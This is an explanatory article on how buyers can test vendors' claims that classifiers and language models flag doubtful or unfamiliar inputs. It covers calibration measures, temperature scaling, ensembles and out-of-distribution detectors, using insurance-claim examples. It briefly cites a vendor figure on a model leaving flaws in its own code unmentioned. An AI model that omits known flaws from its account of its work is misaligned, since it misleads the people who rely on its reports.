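# Can a buyer verify that an AI model flags its low-confidence and out-of-distribution outputs?

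## What does a vendor claim when it says a model flags its doubtful outputs?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Both get some answers wrong, and a wrong answer usually looks just like a right one. Vendors therefore often advertise that their system marks the outputs most likely to be wrong, so that a person can check those and leave the rest alone. Whether a buyer can verify this depends largely on what the vendor has claimed, and vendors' own pages are often muddled about it.

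An insurer might use software to read incoming claims and send each one to the motor, household, travel or injury team. For every claim, the software returns a team and a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as "household, 0.91". The score usually comes from the same calculation that picks the team. The insurer chooses a threshold, say 0.85. When a claim scores below the threshold, the software flags it and a clerk decides where it goes. The other claims go straight to a team unchecked. These are the accepted outputs, and coverage is their share of the total, so if the software accepts 800 of 1,000 claims, coverage is 80%.

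Language models often flag doubt with a sentence such as "I don't know" instead of a number. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts answers to factual questions into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, where the model does not guess. An abstention serves the same purpose as a low score, since someone else then has to find the answer. A newer kind of product, the typed decision model, generates no text and returns a probability for each option the caller supplies. The company TypeSafe announced one, called Jev, on 15 September 2026, and AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* describes its confidence as a help in deciding when to act and when to defer. Deußer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, describe the pattern TypeSafe advocates, in which software acts on the confident answers and passes the rest to a person or a larger model, as in the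 insurer's arrangement.

### Four different claims

A vendor's claim that "the model knows when it is unsure" can mean at least four things, and a product can do some of them but not others.

The vendor may mean that the model's confidence score matches how often the model is right, which statisticians call calibration. *Confidence Scores*, from the classifier vendor Nyckel, calls the score a calibrated probability and explains that roughly 90% of predictions scored at 0.90 should be correct over many predictions. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, the documentation for a product that extracts data from documents, likewise describes a score of 0.95 as "likely correct 19 out of 20 times".

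A more modest claim is that wrong outputs tend to get lower scores than right ones, whether or not the scores match the actual chance of being correct. LandingAI, another seller of document-reading software, claims only this. In *Introducing Confidence Scores*, the company's announcement, Ragsdale warns that a score of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance of being correct, only less certainty than a score of 0.95. The announcement also recommends 0.95 as a starting threshold, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a promise that 95% of the outputs that pass are correct.

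An accuracy promise is a claim that at least a stated share of the accepted outputs is correct. Hyperscience, whose software reads forms for insurers among others, lets the customer set the target and then picks a threshold to meet it. In an example from Hyperscience's *Transcription Accuracy and Automation*, a 99.5% target might lead to 75% "automation", the company's word for coverage, rising to 94% as the software learns from checked samples. The page also disclaims calibration. A field with a machine confidence of 0.8726 is not 87% likely to be right, and in one chart a score of 0.96 goes with an accuracy of about 99.74%. The accuracy promise doesn't require calibrated scores, because the threshold is based on counted errors and the score only has to rank the fields usefully. According to Hyperscience's *Accuracy Harness*, the system keeps sampling data it has already processed, compares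 the sample with known true values, and routes fields to people where it would otherwise miss the target.

Hyperscience's *Hyperautomation for Insurance* offers insurers "up to" 99.5% accuracy and 98% automation, and says the company mathematically guarantees these figures. But "up to" sets only a maximum, so a poor result would not contradict the claim. The help page says that a 99% target for a particular field does not always produce 99%. It also describes a threshold at which errors divided by the total number of fields equal 0.5%. If "total" includes the fields that people handled, then 1,000 fields at 75% coverage could contain 5 errors among 750 accepted outputs, which would make those outputs 99.3% accurate rather than 99.5%.

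The vendor's remaining claim is about inputs. Suppose the insurer starts to cover drones. A drone claim may fit none of the four teams, but the classifier still has to divide its probability among them. Dietterich's 2021 lecture slides, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, list four threats to a classifier's competence: ambiguous inputs, inputs of a kind that people label inconsistently, inputs from regions with little training data, and inputs from a class that was absent from training. Traditional classifiers give an answer in all four cases. Dietterich treats calibrated probabilities and detectors of unusual inputs as separate remedies. They do measure different things, since software can misread a smudged digit on a familiar form and still read a form with a new layout perfectly.

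Vendors run these claims together, often on a single page. Nyckel claims calibration, advises that predictions at 0.85 or above are "generally safe to act on automatically", and then says that a low score can mean the model has seen few similar examples. But if the calibration claim is true, predictions at exactly 0.85 are wrong 15 times in 100, and whether that is safe depends on the consequences of a mistake. The claim about unfamiliar inputs needs separate evidence, because a model that gives low scores to some of them may not do so for most. Microsoft does have a separate "document type" score for how closely a document resembles the training set, although its page lists it with the scores for extracted values.

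Researchers have added to the confusion. The 2026 ICLR Blogposts tutorial *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* traces part of it to the introduction of the field's standard paper. There, Guo and colleagues argue that a diagnostic network should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low, and that it "specifically" needs calibrated confidence to do so. The tutorial objects that choosing the right patients to hand over is a matter of ranking.

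Claims about language models tend to be even less precise. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a product announcement from May 2026, reports that early testers found the model more likely to flag uncertainties about its work. In the company's own evaluations, the model was also about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Both claims compare the model with an older one. The announcement gives no absolute rates and no figure for how often the model flags work that is fine, so a model that flagged everything would satisfy both claims.

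### How to put a number on each claim

Suppose the insurer has *n* outputs and knows which were right. Output *i* has score *c*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢ is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong.

For calibration the usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The insurer sorts the outputs into *B* groups, or bins, by score. For each bin it takes the average score (conf) and the share of right outputs (acc), and then it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

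$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score needs no bins, and it is the average squared distance between score and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-a_i)^2$$

Some authors, including Brom (2026) in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, calculate the Brier score by summing the squared distances over every option instead of scoring only the chosen one. That gives larger numbers, so a buyer should check which version each vendor used before comparing their scores.

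For ranking the measure is the AUROC. Draw one right output and one wrong output at random, with scores *C*⁺ and *C*⁻. The AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(C^{+}>C^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^{+}=C^{-})$$

Random guessing gets 0.5. A result of 1 means that every right output has a higher confidence score than every wrong one, and Brom remarks that only then would confidence be proof of correctness.

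An accuracy promise says that the outputs a model accepts, meaning those it does not flag, are right at at least some target rate, such as 0.95. If the model accepts outputs whose confidence *C* is at least a threshold *t*, their accuracy is *P*(right | *C* ≥ *t*), and coverage, the share of outputs accepted, is *P*(*C* ≥ *t*). A buyer learns little from the promise without a figure for coverage, because most systems can reach a high target by accepting a handful of easy cases and flagging the rest.

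None of these measures covers unfamiliar inputs, since scores and outcomes contain no information about where an input came from.

### Two models that are right equally often

Suppose two models sort the same 1,000 claims, and each sends 900 of them to the right team. Model A gives every claim a confidence score of 0.90. Model B gives 0.99 to 800 claims, all of which it sorts correctly, and 0.95 to the other 200, of which it sorts 100 correctly.

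| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.098 |
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0906 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.944 |
| Highest accuracy on accepted outputs | 90%, at 100% coverage | 100%, at 80% coverage |

A vendor who advertised only the ECE would make Model A look better at flagging than Model B, although it is worse. Model A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every output a score of 0.90 and 90% of them are right, but it is useless for flagging because any threshold either accepts all 1,000 claims or flags them all. Model B has a poor ECE of 0.8 × |1.00 − 0.99| + 0.2 × |0.50 − 0.95| = 0.098, but all its errors are among the 200 claims with the lower score. A right output scores higher than a wrong one in 800 cases out of 900 and ties with it in the other 100, so the AUROC is 0.944. With a threshold of 0.97, the software flags those 200 claims, and the clerks catch all 100 errors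 but also review 100 correct outputs.

The ECE also depends on how the insurer draws the bins. With 10 or 15 bins of equal width, scores of 0.95 and 0.99 fall into the same bin. The average score in that bin is 0.982 and the accuracy is 0.90, so Model B's ECE drops to 0.082 with no change in the model.

The two models have nearly equal Brier scores. Dietterich splits the Brier score into a calibration part, the squared gap between score and accuracy, and a refinement part, which is small when each group of outputs is almost all right or almost all wrong. The calibration and refinement parts are 0 and 0.09 for Model A, and about 0.041 and 0.05 for Model B. Model B's worse calibration almost exactly offsets its better refinement, so the total score doesn't show either difference.

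Calibration is useful because it lets a buyer choose a threshold without labels. By Brom's rule, if the scores are calibrated, the cheapest policy is to accept an output when its score exceeds 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a mistake). If a review costs the insurer €8 and a misrouted claim costs €100, the threshold is 0.92. With Model A, the software flags everything and the insurer pays €8,000 for reviews. This is the correct choice, since accepting everything would cost €10,000. With Model B, both scores exceed 0.92, so the software accepts everything and the insurer pays the €10,000. If the insurer had first checked Model B against its own labels, it would have set the threshold at 0.97 and paid €1,600.

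The insurer could also use those labels to correct Model B's confidence scores, reading 0.99 as 1.00 and 0.95 as 0.50. On these 1,000 claims, that would reduce the ECE to zero and leave the AUROC unchanged. The insurer can't fix Model A this way, because its scores don't distinguish one claim from another. Poor ranking is therefore a more serious defect than poor calibration for someone buying flags.

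### Why a score never certifies one output

A model is calibrated if, among all outputs with score *c*, a share *c* is right. Because this is an average over every output with that score, it can hide groups whose accuracy is very different from *c*. Suppose Models A and B gave identical answers and the 200 troublesome claims were all travel claims. Model A's score of 0.90 would still match its accuracy across all the claims, and its ECE would still be zero, even though only half the travel claims went to the right team. The insurer could address this by measuring travel claims separately, but the same problem could occur within a subgroup of them, such as handwritten claims, and again within smaller subgroups.

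A single insurance claim goes either to the right team or to the wrong one. Dietterich notes that nobody can measure the true probability at a single input without many examples identical to it, which a buyer almost never has. A calibrated score of 0.97 means that about 97 in 100 of the claims with similar scores go to the right team. That is useful for staffing a review desk or comparing risks. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a lay introduction from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a doctor who would order different further tests after a scan showing a 0.1% chance of disease than after one showing 30%, though disease is unlikely in both cases. But if a claim scored at 0.97 goes to the wrong team, the policyholder can't conclude from that error that the score was false, nor can the insurer cite the score as evidence that this particular claim was checked.

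### What a buyer can see

Most buyers use the model through an interface to the vendor's computers. They have their inputs, the model's outputs, perhaps its scores, and whatever labels they can produce themselves, such as which team finally settled each claim. They usually lack the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the training data and the vendor's internal tests.

TypeSafe's Jev is a fair example. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence on such products, lists what TypeSafe has made public: a price of 4.2 US cents per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a limit of 255 options per question, response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, and the name of the training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. TypeSafe has not published the architecture, training data or training reward. It also publishes no results on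 public benchmarks, and instead reports how Jev compares with the average answer of two leading models. Agreement with those models is some evidence of quality, but all three can be wrong together, and it doesn't show how often the answers Jev scores at 0.90 are right on an insurer's claims.

Microsoft notes that some document fields come back without a confidence score. The word "confidence" also means different things in different products. According to Brom, Jev's confidence figure is a rescaled version of its top probability, so a yes-or-no answer with a probability of 0.90 has a confidence of 0.80. A buyer who tested that figure as if it were a probability would find it miscalibrated, even if the underlying probabilities were well calibrated.

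Still, a buyer who has the scores and enough labelled cases can compute every measure in the table above without the vendor's help. A buyer who receives only flags, or a language model's "I don't know", can compute coverage and the accuracy of the accepted outputs but not the ECE. In ordinary operation, however, clerks review the flagged claims, so the insurer learns a lot about the flagged outputs and almost nothing about the accepted ones, where any failure to flag doubtful outputs would appear. The insurer therefore has to pay people to check some unflagged claims too.

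Flagging of unfamiliar inputs is harder to test, because "unfamiliar" means unlike the training data, which the buyer has not seen. The insurer can submit drone claims and check the scores, but it cannot be sure that drone claims are new to the model or that the next unfamiliar input will resemble them.

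## How does a classifier arrive at a confidence score, and why is it often too high?

Most classifiers on sale today are neural networks. A network turns the input into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the network outputs the class with the highest logit.

Suppose the insurer's software had only three teams to choose from, and that it gave a burst-pipe claim raw scores of 4 for household, 2 for motor and 1 for travel. To get probabilities, the software applies a formula called the softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score *z* and divides the result by the total:

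$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The three powers are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 64.71. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.844 for household, 0.114 for motor and 0.042 for travel, and the software reports "household, 0.844". Brom describes typed decision models the same way, except that a single function scores whatever options the caller supplies.

This calculation does not use any record of how often the software has been right. The softmax just makes the numbers positive and makes them add up to 1. It depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, so −6, −8 and −9 would give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. A drone claim with low raw scores for every team can therefore still get a probability of 0.844 for one of them.

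### Why training pushes confidence up

Any resemblance between 0.844 and a real frequency comes from training, which adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log loss. For one example, the log loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct class. The log loss for the burst pipe claim is 0.17. If the claim had belonged to the motor team, it would have been 2.17.

In theory this should produce calibrated scores, since the expected log loss over all possible inputs is lowest when the probabilities are the true ones. But training uses a limited set of examples, and a large network can learn to classify nearly all of them correctly, so the confidence that matches its accuracy on them is close to 1. Scaling up the raw scores is then an easy way to reduce the loss further. Doubling the burst-pipe scores to 8, 4 and 2 doesn't change which class the classifier picks,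 but it raises the confidence to 0.980 and cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02.

The same stretching can increase the loss on new claims. Suppose 100 new claims all get the burst-pipe scores, but 90 belong to household and 10 to motor. The average log loss rises from 0.37 with the original scores to 0.42 with the doubled ones, because the loss on each of the ten mistakes rises from 2.17 to 4.02. Accuracy stays at 90%, while confidence goes from slightly too low to much too high.

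Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* when they trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. When they lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) after 250 passes through the data, both the log loss and the error rate on test images dropped. The log loss then rose while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest log loss would have produced better probabilities but a less accurate classifier.

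They also found that the ECE grew as they made networks deeper or wider, and shrank as they penalised large weights more heavily, but they did not claim that these changes caused the differences. The ECE was typically between 4% and 10% across their image and document classifiers. The highest figure, 16.53%, came from a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a much smaller and older design, had an ECE of 4.85% on the same dataset.

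It is doubtful that older networks were well calibrated and that overconfidence came only with modern ones, as the standard account says. Johansson and Gabrielsson compared networks on 25 two-class tasks in 2019 and found that simple ones were often poorly calibrated too, as cited in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026). According to a mathematical analysis cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), network size doesn't fully explain overconfidence either.

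### The usual repairs

The simplest repair, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same positive number *T* before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With *T* = 2, the burst-pipe scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. Household is still the top class, but with lower confidence. A temperature below 1 would have raised the confidence. To choose *T*, someone finds the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples not used in training, which takes a fraction of a second.

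This correction fits only one number, but it works very well. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of their worst network from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 5.48% to 1.86%. The improvement was smaller on news articles in 20 categories, from 8.02% to 4.11%. A more flexible correction, which fits a whole matrix of numbers, raised the worst network's ECE to 25.49% because it had far too many numbers to fit to 5,000 held-out images.

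Platt scaling is older and was designed for classifiers with two classes. It takes the raw score *z* for one of them, say "fraud", and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that, for two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with *b* set to 0. A nonzero *b* helps when a model favours one class too much. For example, a fraud detector trained on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent claims will flag fraud too often in ordinary traffic, and a negative *b* corrects for that.

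A buyer who receives the probability of every class can apply either method without access to the model, because the logarithm of a softmax probability is the raw score minus a constant that cancels out. Rounding can prevent this, though. Brom had to work with probabilities rounded to two decimals, which turns 0.003 into 0.00, and zero has no logarithm.

The buyer also needs labelled examples, but perhaps not many. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), temperature scaling brought an image classifier's ECE to 0.0106 with 5,000 labelled examples and to 0.0244 with 250, though this result covers only one model on one ten-class task. The labelled examples must also come from the same source as the later inputs, which is a harder condition to meet. Guo and colleagues assumed it throughout.

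An ensemble needs no extra labels. The developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. The networks mostly agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the average. For example, if three networks give the label "household" probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.30, the ensemble's score is 0.75. An ensemble takes several times the computing and storage of a single network, and only someone who can train the model, usually the vendor, can build one.

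### Why a new temperature doesn't improve the flags

For a two-class model, let *d* be the gap between the higher and the lower raw score. The confidence after temperature scaling is

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Whatever the temperature, a bigger gap gives a higher confidence. Suppose a correct output has a gap of 2 and a mistake has a gap of 3. Their scores are 0.88 and 0.95 at *T* = 1, and 0.73 and 0.82 at *T* = 2, so the mistake stays on top. Every other pair of outputs keeps its order as well, which means that the AUROC cannot change. For any threshold on the old scores there is a threshold on the new ones that flags exactly the same outputs. (Platt scaling can change the order when *b* isn't 0, because it raises confidence in one class and lowers it in the other.)

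With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how outputs rank by confidence. Compare the burst-pipe claim with another whose raw scores are 3, 1.4 and −6. At *T* = 1 the burst pipe ranks higher, at 0.844 against 0.832. At *T* = 2 it ranks lower, at 0.629 against 0.685, because the higher temperature also makes its third option more probable. Researchers have disagreed about whether such changes help. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that they are rare and that temperature scaling has little effect on which outputs a model should accept first. In their experiments, better ordering required scores that use more information, such as the network's internal features.

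*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports the effect of temperature scaling on a model that assigns each pixel of an image to a class. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose slightly, from 0.035 to 0.043, and the AUROC for detecting errors stayed at 0.722. The model was already close to calibrated, so there was little calibration error to remove.

### What happens when the inputs change

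Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what becomes of these repairs when new inputs stop resembling the old ones. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and then distorted the test photographs with blur, noise and similar damage, using 16 types at five strengths. They also took a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements and randomly replaced some of the categories in its data. The repairs were fitted on clean data only. The median ECE over the altered versions of each dataset was:

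| | No repair | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Advertisement clicks | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling still helped on the photographs, but it helped less as the damage grew. After scaling, a quarter of the altered CIFAR-10 sets had an ECE of 0.180 or more. On the advertisement data, scaling gave worse results than leaving the confidence scores uncorrected. A single temperature corrects for the model's overconfidence on the clean examples, so the correction is too small when accuracy falls further than confidence does.

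Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten, but they did not eliminate overconfidence. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them with sequences from 60 other classes mixed in. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

### Do these results hold for current models?

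The earlier finding that has held up least well is that confidence scores are too high. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested newer image classifiers on ImageNet and found them underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, mostly because its scores were too low. An older design, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate at 81.8% but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced both errors to about 0.02, so it still works on familiar data.

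Damage to an image tends to raise a model's confidence relative to its accuracy. The newer models were underconfident on clean images, so their ECE at first improved as damage increased. Temperature scaling corrects that underconfidence before any damage occurs. For one model, EVA, ECE was 0.018 higher with scaling than without it at the second most severe level of damage, and 0.034 higher at the most severe. A buyer who recalibrates such a model on clean data could therefore make its scores less trustworthy on damaged inputs.

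Newer models are not always cautious. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to four sets of medical images, the favourable pattern disappeared, and calibration again got worse as errors increased. They suspect the pattern appeared on ImageNet because the models had been pretrained on huge numbers of similar pictures. Calibration on an insurer's scanned forms may well be closer to the medical results than to the ImageNet results.

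Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested calibration under changes that occur in practice, such as a new scanner or a different patient population. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models that started from a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and changed inputs. Ensembles still improved calibration. For single models, adding some unrelated pictures to the calibration data improved calibration on changed inputs but often worsened it on familiar ones.

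There is less evidence on text, and it seems to point more towards overconfidence. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) lists several studies that found overconfidence in BERT-type classifiers, which are language models that usually label text rather than write it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) tested one such model on whether two database entries described the same thing. The best temperatures were mostly above 1, which indicates overconfidence, but temperature scaling reduced the ECE by only 8% to 24% on the public datasets.

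Text classifiers also get more answers wrong when the source of the text changes. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, trained classifiers to sort social-media posts into joy, sadness, anger or fear, using ten datasets in five languages. They scored quality out of 100, giving each emotion equal weight. Classifiers tested on the dataset they were trained on scored about one point higher, on average, than the best systems that had seen no labelled examples. Classifiers trained on a different dataset scored 8 to 15 points lower than those systems. Unless confidence drops as far as accuracy does, a temperature fitted on the first source will leave confidence scores too high on the second.

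### Confidence near 1, far from all the data

The altered photographs still showed known things. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common type of network becomes almost certain about inputs that are unlike anything in training. These networks are built from ReLUs, simple units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As a result, their raw scores can only be straight-line functions of the input, with a limited number of bends.

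If each input is just two numbers, it can be drawn as a point on an endless flat sheet, with the training data clustered in the middle. The network divides the sheet into a finite number of straight-edged pieces, and within each piece every class's raw score changes at a constant slope. The outermost pieces have no outer edge, so a point moving away from the middle in a straight line eventually enters one and never leaves it. From there on the slopes stay fixed, so the class whose score rises fastest in that direction gets further ahead with distance, and the softmax turns the growing gap into a confidence that approaches 1, even though no training example is nearby. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have exactly the same slopes.

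Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 2 halves the gap between them, but moving the input about twice as far from the training data restores it, so no fixed temperature can prevent high confidence far from that data. Some other designs, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem. Their raw scores depend on the distance to stored training examples and fade to zero far from all of them, which leaves every class with about the same probability.

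The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, because a pixel can be only so bright, so Hein and colleagues measured confidence within that limit. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test images. It averaged 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, where every answer is wrong, and 0.825 on random noise. They then trained the network to be unsure about noise. Its confidence fell to 0.100 on noise, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and to 0.263 on house numbers. But it was still 0.764 on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of other kinds of object. The hard case is unfamiliar inputs that look roughly like the training data, such as a drone claim written on the insurer's usual form.

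This proof doesn't cover language models or many newer text classifiers, because they contain other kinds of unit, but they may still have the same problem. Dedicated detectors of unfamiliar inputs exist because a softmax score alone is weak evidence that an input is familiar.

### How a good average hides a bad group

Even on familiar inputs, an overall ECE of zero can hide a badly calibrated group, as it did with Model A's travel claims. Suppose 800 typed claims and 200 handwritten ones all get a score of 0.90, and the software sends 95% of the typed claims and 70% of the handwritten ones to the right team. The overall ECE is zero, but it is 0.05 for typed claims, whose scores are too low, and 0.20 for handwritten ones, whose scores are far too high.

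A single temperature can't correct this. Raising it would bring the scores for handwritten claims closer to their actual accuracy but move the scores for typed claims further from theirs. The insurer could fit a temperature to each group, but it would need labelled examples of both and a way to tell them apart. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* mentions a version of this for rare classes, in which researchers group classes by frequency, then test and recalibrate each group separately. The general requirement, called multicalibration, is that scores match accuracy within each of many subgroups, but people can test this only for subgroups they have thought of.

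The groups can also be ranges of confidence. Brom notes that a single temperature is known to correct some ranges better than others, so scores that are accurate around 0.6 may be off around 0.97, where a cautious buyer is likely to set the threshold. Wide bins can hide such errors, as they hid part of Model B's, which is one reason *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* reports the Brier score alongside the ECE.

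For a buyer, the mix of cases matters as much as the model. Suppose the vendor measured its ECE of zero on claims that were 80% typed, but 80% of the insurer's claims are handwritten. The software would then be right on 75% of the claims it scores at 0.90, and its ECE would be 0.15, even though it handles each kind of claim exactly as before.

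## How do detectors of unfamiliar inputs work, and where do they fail?

An input can be unfamiliar in two ways. In a semantic shift, also called a new-class shift, the input belongs to none of the classes the software can choose from. A drone claim, for example, belongs to none of the insurer's teams, so every answer the software can give is wrong. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same. If customers start to photograph their forms with a phone instead of scanning them, a burst pipe still belongs to household, but the software may read the photograph less accurately. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) also counts new varieties of a known class as covariate shifts, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape shown to a classifier that separates apes from bears.

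A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Its developer first has to decide whether it should catch new classes, any change at all, or any likely error. Suppose the insurer receives 900 scanned claims, 60 phone photographs and 40 drone claims, and the software is right on 95% of the scans, 80% of the photographs and none of the drones. Even a perfect detector gives very different results for each goal:

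| What the detector should catch | Claims flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 40 | 0 | 57 |
| Any change | 100 | 48 | 45 |
| Any error | 97 | 0 | 0 |

Most buyers probably want to catch errors, but researchers mostly test whether detectors of unfamiliar inputs catch new classes. In those tests, flagging one of the 45 misrouted scans counts as a false alarm, because the scan is familiar. Jaeger and colleagues object that researchers justify this work by the need to catch a classifier's failures but then measure something else. However, the insurer would not learn from an error detector that it needs a drone team.

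Detecting every change in the input also conflicts with good model design. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that developers deliberately build models to give the same answer when only the appearance of an input changes. As a model gets better at handling phone photographs, its confidence becomes less useful for detecting them.

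### Five scores for one drone claim

In the three-team version of the software, the burst-pipe claim has raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, and a drone claim has −6, −8 and −9.

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, max *p*ₖ. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it for detecting both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs, since both tend to have lower top probabilities than correct outputs. It doesn't distinguish the two claims here, because both score 0.844.

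The energy score keeps the overall level of the raw scores, which the softmax discards:

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The burst pipe has an energy of −4.17 and the drone claim has 5.83. Higher energy means a less familiar input, so a threshold of 0 would flag the drone claim. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example of such a pair. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph a confidence of 1.0 and an image of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the classifier accepted 51% of images from six unfamiliar datasets using softmax confidence and 33% using energy.

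Energy-based detectors still have the problem that Hein and colleagues proved. If the top raw score keeps rising as an input moves away from the training data, the input's energy keeps falling, and the input looks more and more familiar.

Two other scores use features, the list of numbers to which a network reduces each input just before it computes the raw scores. Suppose there are only two features. Household claims in the training data centre on (6, 1), with a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. The burst pipe is at (9, 1) and the drone claim at (6, 3), and household is the nearest class for both. In a straight line the drone is closer to the centre, at a distance of 2 against 3. But household claims vary a lot in the first feature and very little in the second, so the drone is the stranger of the two. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. It measures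 how far the features *f*(*x*) are from the average *μ*꜀ of each class, relative to the spread *Σ* of the training data, and keeps the smallest result:

$$M(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This gives 3²/4 = 2.25 for the burst pipe and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the drone. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the score and combined its values from several layers of the network.

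The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of each class. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) scales every feature list *f* to length 1 and measures the distance to the *k*-th closest training example:

$$r_k(x)=\left\|\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}-\frac{f(x_{(k)})}{\|f(x_{(k)})\|}\right\|$$

If the burst pipe claim is 0.03 away from its fifth-closest stored claim and the drone claim is 0.14 away from its own, a threshold of 0.10 flags only the drone claim.

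The remaining approach changes the model itself. In outlier exposure, which *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) introduced, the developer collects sample outliers and trains the classifier to be undecided about them. With *K* classes, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[-\ln p_y(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k(x')\right]$$

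where *y* is the correct class and *λ* sets how much the outliers count. If the drone claim were one of the outliers, its present probabilities would cost 1.84, and the lowest possible cost, 1.10, would require a probability of one third for each team. The developer hopes that the model will also become undecided about outliers it has never seen.

| Score | Burst pipe | Drone | What someone needs to compute it |
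|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.844 | 0.844 | The class probabilities |
| Energy | −4.17 | 5.83 | The raw scores |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.25 | 16 | The features, and class averages and spread from the training data |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.03 | 0.14 | The features, and stored features of training examples |
| Highest probability after outlier exposure | about 0.84 | 0.33 at best | The ability to retrain the model, and sample outliers |

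A buyer who sees only the vendor's outputs can therefore compute just the top row, the weakest score in this example. Even the full list of class probabilities isn't enough to compute the energy, because the energy depends on the overall level of the raw scores and the probabilities show only the gaps between them. The vendor has to supply the other scores.

### How well the scores do on benchmarks

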